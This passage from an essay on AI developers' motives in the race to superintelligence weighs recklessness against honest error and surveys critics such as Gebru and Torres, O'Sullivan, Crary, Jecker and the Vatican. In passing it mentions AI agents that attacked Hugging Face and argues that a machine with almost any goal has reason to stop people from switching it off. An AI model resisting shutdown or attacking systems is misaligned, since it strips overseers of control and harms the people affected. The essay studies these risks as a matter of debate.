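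A better test would be a case in which present and future people want different things. A company might, for example, develop a machine that serves its customers well but that no later generation could switch off or replace. A developer who cared only about the living might sell it, while one who cared about their descendants would keep some way for them to take back control, even if that made the machine less profitable. Private messages would also help, because people have less reason to pose in them. Altman's 2015 email to Musk, for instance, suggests that Altman already believed there was a race to build AI before OpenAI existed.

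There is more evidence about what developers would do if their competitors stopped, but it is mixed. Amodei claims that a halt is infeasible, which is consistent with feeling forced to compete, but he also claims that it is undesirable, which suggests that he might continue even if he were free to stop. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, and that most of any slowdown must apply to the whole industry. A company might say this because it felt forced to compete or because it simply wanted to win. Coxon told Axios that people in the industry are excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and can use this fear to justify pushing ahead.

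Different explanations can also be true of different people in the same company, or of one person on different days. On the available evidence, complete indifference is the least likely explanation for Anthropic, since even a researcher who resigned in protest found its concern sincere. But concern about AI killing people doesn't imply concern for future generations, and everything the companies have given up so far would also have made sense if they cared only about people alive today.

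### Indifference, recklessness and honest error

How much developers deserve blame depends on which explanation is true. Suppose three people each own a dam above a town, and each dam has a 10% chance of bursting if its reservoir is full. The first owner knows this and keeps his reservoir full because he does not care whether the townspeople drown. The second also knows and worries about them, but keeps hers full because a competitor would otherwise take her customers. The third keeps his full because a competent engineer inspected the dam and mistakenly told him it was sound. If a dam bursts, the deaths are equally bad whoever owns it, but most people would blame the first owner most and the third hardly at all.

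The second owner is reckless, unless she has a much better justification than keeping her customers. Under the American Model Penal Code, on which many states base their criminal law, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Someone can do that and still feel terrible about it. Her concern counts in her favour if it leads her to warn the town, repair the dam and lower the water whenever she can, but it is hardly an excuse if she does nothing.

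Developers who have published their own estimates of the danger, such as Hubinger and Amodei, cannot use the third owner's defence that he had no idea of it. Neither can a company that has described the danger in a prospectus. They could still be honestly mistaken about whether the risk is justified, for instance if they have good grounds for thinking that a careless rival would otherwise build something worse. The Tribune assumes that this race defence fails when it calls the race a "reckless gamble".

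An honest mistake also requires an honest effort to find the truth. If the third owner had consulted five engineers and, because repairs would ruin him, believed the only one who said the dam was safe, he would deserve a good deal of blame. A founder who could lose billions by concluding that the race is avoidable has a similar reason to distrust his own judgement, and he should let people with no stake in the company examine that judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, which is a step in that direction. But the evaluators' job is to examine the companies and their models, not whether anyone needs to race, and the founder may be most biased on that question.

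According to Coxon, some researchers at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes. If they have never seriously thought about the danger, they have not consciously disregarded it. That is closer to negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, and people usually blame it less than recklessness. But ignorance is a weaker excuse once warnings are widespread. Coxon's resignation post alone had drawn more than 115 million views by the time the Free Press Journal reported on it.

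A person can hold an unusual moral theory without being callous. A follower of Narveson would not mourn the generations that extinction prevents, but she could still care deeply about everyone who does go on to live. An economist who discounts the future may also have thought hard about why. If either is wrong, the mistake is a sincere one about ethics, and philosophers disagree about how much people are to blame for such mistakes. Someone who never wonders what happens after his own death cannot claim a sincere ethical mistake as a defence.

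Whether the gamble is wrong doesn't depend on the developers' feelings or motives. A superintelligence with a 10% chance of killing everyone is just as dangerous if its makers love their grandchildren, and a launch that was safe and fair to everyone would not become wrong because the person who ordered it wanted to be rich. Many philosophers make an exception for someone who intends the deaths, but none of the four developers described above wants anyone to die.

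Motives matter more for predicting what developers will do next. Developers who feel trapped should welcome a treaty that binds everyone, and have little reason to cheat once they are sure the others are complying. Those who do not care about future generations, and those convinced that superintelligence is the best thing they could leave to them, would have a reason to cheat whenever they could avoid detection.

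## Critics who reject the way the question is put

Most of the arguments so far compare what superintelligence might do for humanity with the chance that it kills everyone. Some critics refuse to make this comparison because they think it accepts the AI companies' picture of the future and leaves out the people AI already harms.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Émile Torres, who classified the views on extinction, once belonged to the longtermist movement and now opposes it. Torres wrote *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms. Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence comes from seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym. A guide to the paper by Globaia defines them roughly as follows:

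- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, began in the late 1980s and combined hopes of endless growth in intelligence and lifespan with a belief in free markets.
- Singularitarianism expects self-improving machines to surpass us and change the world beyond recognition.
- Cosmism wants our descendants, many of them digital, to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
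- Rationalism is a community that tries to improve human reasoning, and many of its members have concluded that AI is the most important thing to work on.
- Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism makes the long-term future a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Later transhumanists hoped that genetic engineering and AI could improve people within a single generation, without selective breeding. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active Extropians in the 1990s. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", also took part in the movement. Jaiswal (2025), summarising the paper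 in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, writes that technology billionaires then gave tens of billions of dollars to these causes.

Gebru and Torres also claim that the prejudices of the old eugenicists survive in these movements. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks, for instance, includes the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than brighter ones. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people that deducted points for an average IQ. The system gave low scores to people who worked on poverty or climate change and the highest to people who worked on AI.

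The paper concludes that the companies' promise of utopia and their warning of extinction are two sides of the same coin. Torres says in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that people who fear AI and people who want to accelerate it imagine the same digital future in space, and differ mainly over how likely the machines are to kill everyone first. The promise attracts money, and the warning lets companies present themselves as humanity's protectors. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, accuses the companies of using the language of safety to escape responsibility for systems that harm marginalised groups.

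Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that nobody can properly test whether a machine that is supposed to do everything is safe, because nobody can list what it has to do and where it will be used. An engineer can test a program that reads X-rays because its makers can specify both. Häggström, who fears extinction, makes almost the same complaint about AI companies' safety tests.

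### Guilt by association

The essay *Against TESCREALISM* objects that a movement's ancestry proves nothing about its merits. If it did, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. The objection is sound when applied to the arguments that superintelligence is dangerous. Whatever the movement's history, a machine with almost any goal has reason to stop people from switching it off.

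The origins of a belief can still matter in two ways. If people believe in a danger because their friends do, their agreement is weaker evidence of it, although Hinton and many of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey have no known tie to these movements. Origins can also explain unstated assumptions. *The Problem with Intelligence* suggests that people fear superintelligence partly because they equate intelligence with dominance, an idea with roots in colonialism and scientific racism. That may be true of some people's fears, but the machine Yudkowsky and Soares describe is dangerous because it needs resources that people are using, not because it wants to dominate them.

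Others object that the label "TESCREAL" lumps together people who disagree. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, notes that it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and Marc Andreessen, who calls delay murder. Brennan concedes that the two men share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as the belief that intelligent descendants of humanity should spread to the stars. But Republicans and Democrats also share a belief in elections, and a theory that treated them as one movement would explain little about either party. Even *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which criticises how people talk about general AI, warns that sceptics such as Gebru and Torres risk making their opponents look more alike than they are.

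Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about the climate, regardless of what they think about future generations. This is mostly right about priorities but less convincing about goals. A person who hopes for digital heirs and a person who hopes for human grandchildren could agree on every probability and still want different things from AI.

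### Whether talk of extinction helps the companies

O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that executives gain power by warning of catastrophe. The warnings make them indispensable, since only they seem to understand the danger. They can then demand vast investment and light regulation, while ordinary complaints about working conditions or pollution look trivial by comparison. His example is Elon Musk, who has called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to O'Sullivan, Musk's own AI company pollutes the air of Boxtown, a largely Black, working-class district of Memphis, with nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde.

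His best evidence that profit comes first is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to dismiss Sam Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. This shows that a safety-minded board could not control the company, which is also a reason to fear the company more if what it is building could kill people.

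Events since then support O'Sullivan only in part. The voluntary White House Accord and President Trump's Super Intelligence Force both give the industry a large role in supervising itself. But Trump has dismissed the warnings, so fear of extinction does not explain his light regulation well. Legislators who took the warnings seriously have instead proposed banning superintelligence, which is not a result the industry would want from a marketing campaign.

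A warning can be profitable and true. A locksmith gains by warning people about burglars, so his customers should check what he says, but he may still be right. Jacob Coxon, who had nothing to sell, gave up his Anthropic shares to repeat the warning.

### The worth of people alive now

In a March 2026 lecture at the New School in New York, which Public Seminar published, the philosopher Alice Crary argued that longtermist philosophers provide moral cover for AI companies, because the prospect of trillions of flourishing digital people can make the exploitation of workers and damage to the climate seem minor by comparison. She cited a projection that by 2030 AI companies will use as much energy as Japan does today.

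Crary's deeper objection is to adding up wellbeing at all. She appeals to John Rawls's complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons, and to Immanuel Kant's idea that each person has a dignity beyond any price. She also thinks that a sum of wellbeing hides injustice, because it leaves out why a community is poor or polluted, including who took its land or put the factory there.

This argument is strong against anyone who excuses present harms by pointing to the size of the future, but weaker as a description of what longtermism recommends. Bostrom's arithmetic favours almost any useful delay, so it gives companies no reason to hurry or to mistreat workers in the meantime. Longtermism's donors also do not always get a philosophy that suits their interests. Crary notes that Musk gave $14 million to the Future of Life Institute, which she calls longtermist. The institute now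 campaigns to prohibit the superintelligence that Musk's company wants to build.

Crary also doubts that language models are on the way to general intelligence. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary 2026), she says general intelligence would require agency, the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in even though they may have lacked this ability. And if a superintelligence did kill everyone within a decade, its victims would include the workers she wants to protect. Respect for the dignity of each person is as good a reason as any not to risk their lives.

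Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, make a similar complaint from bioethics. They begin with a Buddhist tale about a hare who mistakes a falling fruit for the end of the world and starts a stampede. They argue that "calamity thinking" about AI draws attention away from harms already happening. In one preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. In Mozambique, about 90% of people have no internet access, so their needs hardly appear in the data used to train AI systems.

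They also argue that it is inconsistent to halt AI because it might end humanity while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. They assume that these dangers are at least as likely as AI to become existential, but they offer no estimate. Brennan cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in a thousand chance that climate change causes human extinction, which is far below the median answer about AI in the AI Impacts survey. Neither figure is reliable, but even if the dangers were equal, neglecting one would not justify neglecting another.

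Their most original suggestion concerns future people. Some African philosophers regard past, present and future generations as one family. On this view, people can care about their descendants as relatives and may still put the living first, much as parents look after their children while saving for grandchildren. This gives a reason to keep humanity going that doesn't depend on adding up possible lives. But it leaves open how much the living should give up, and it gives little help in weighing a family's claims against a stranger's.

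### Religious objections

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, teaches that people's worth comes from God, who created them in his image, and not from their abilities. A machine that outperformed everyone would therefore have no better claim to the Earth than a person with severe dementia. This teaching contradicts Larry Page's reported view that the best intelligence should win, and the idea that humanity could improve the world by giving way to more intelligent successors.

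The note describes human intelligence as belonging to a living body and to relationships with other people and with God, and it calls AI a product of that intelligence rather than an artificial version of it. It warns that people who look to general AI for meaning are making an idol. Unlike traditional idols, which had mouths but could not speak, AI at least seems to speak. The note says that people who worship something they made end up worshipping themselves and becoming slaves to their own work.

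Even so, the Vatican does not dismiss the danger. The note mentions researchers who fear that autonomous weapons could come to threaten humanity's survival, and says that this deserves serious attention. It also expresses concern about the power that a few companies hold. Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because AI, like the industrial revolution in Leo XIII's time, poses new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

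American evangelicals have drawn a calmer conclusion from similar beliefs. *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019), from the Southern Baptists' ethics commission, says that Christians need not fear the future, because nothing people make can defeat God's plan or replace humanity. It also says that people may not hand their moral responsibility to a machine, so it doesn't excuse recklessness. But confidence that God will preserve humanity could make a believer less careful than the evidence warrants, and people who don't share that belief have not agreed to rely on it.

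Readers who reject the theology can still hold, as Kant did, that a person's worth doesn't depend on ability. The theology is harder to apply to a machine that could suffer, because if only beings in God's image have full dignity, the machine would lack it however much it suffered. But Catholic teaching forbids needless cruelty to animals, which also lack that dignity, and the Church could extend the same protection to machines.

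### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

O'Sullivan says, as do Jecker and colleagues, that attention to extinction displaces attention to present harms, but neither measures this effect. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested for it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three pre-registered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

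Other surveys fit this result. *AI and the falling sky* cites a 2023 poll by the journal Nature, in which 58% of 1,600 scientists said that AI tools could entrench bias and 55% said they could make fraud easier. The poll was about AI in science, so extinction unsurprisingly hardly came up. But the scientists were evidently still concerned about bias in a year full of warnings about extinction. In the ABC News poll, about twice as many Americans saw a high risk of mass job losses as of human extinction.

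These findings count against the claim that frightened citizens stop caring about everything else. They are weaker evidence about governments and research funders, which have to divide limited money even though people can worry about two things at once. Gebru says in the Truthdig conversation that people with these ideas now lead the funding of AI and are "preventing me from doing my job". Her testimony deserves weight, though she is only one researcher and competes for the same money.

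O'Sullivan's evidence about governments is mixed. He says that President Biden's 2023 order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its firmest duties on the makers of very large models. Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, so workers and people worried about extinction both lost their protections. O'Sullivan also concedes that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms as well as future ones. To show that talk of extinction draws governments away from present harms, someone would have to compare their budgets and laws with what they would have done otherwise. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot make that comparison.

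### The same restraint for different reasons

The critics want different questions answered, and by different people. Their answers would also restrain AI companies to different degrees.

| Critic | Question to ask instead | Who would have to answer | Restraint the critic supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres | Why build a machine for everything when people could test one built for a definite task? | Developers and their funders | Only systems with a defined purpose |
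| O’Sullivan | Who gets to decide what kinds of AI people build? | Governments and the public | Proof of safety before release, and international limits on the most dangerous research |
| Crary | Whom does AI injure now, and what history made that possible? | The companies and the philosophers who defend them | Keeping private money out of politics, journalism and education |
| Jecker and colleagues | Who gets the benefits of AI, and who bears all its harms? | Regulators and ethicists with no stake in the industry | Strong regulation, but they warn that a halt might deprive people of AI's benefits |
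| The Vatican | Does this technology serve the dignity of every person? | Everyone who designs, regulates or uses it | AI as a tool under human responsibility |

Several of these restraints would stop superintelligence even if people disagreed about the odds of extinction. Gebru and Torres's rule is stricter than the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want, because it would also exclude today's general-purpose chatbots. According to Brennan, Torres supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. O'Sullivan demands essentially the same proof of safety as Häggström. Hinton and the Pope's adviser Paolo Benanti signed the same call for a prohibition. A cap on computing power would serve both people who fear a runaway machine and people who live beside the data centres and power stations.

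Disagreements over the details would strain the alliance. A treaty that banned superintelligence but let police keep using biased software would satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares without addressing Gebru's main complaint. O'Sullivan, who fears that emergencies concentrate power, would have reason to distrust a treaty that let a few governments inspect everyone's chips and bomb data centres. Jecker and colleagues would want the treaty to allow medical AI, which most opponents of superintelligence could accept if the systems stayed narrow.

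The allies would split permanently if researchers learned to align a superintelligence. Bostrom would then want to launch it, and many who fear extinction would have no further objection. O'Sullivan would still ask who had authorised it, and a perfectly obedient machine controlled by one company might alarm him more than a faulty one.
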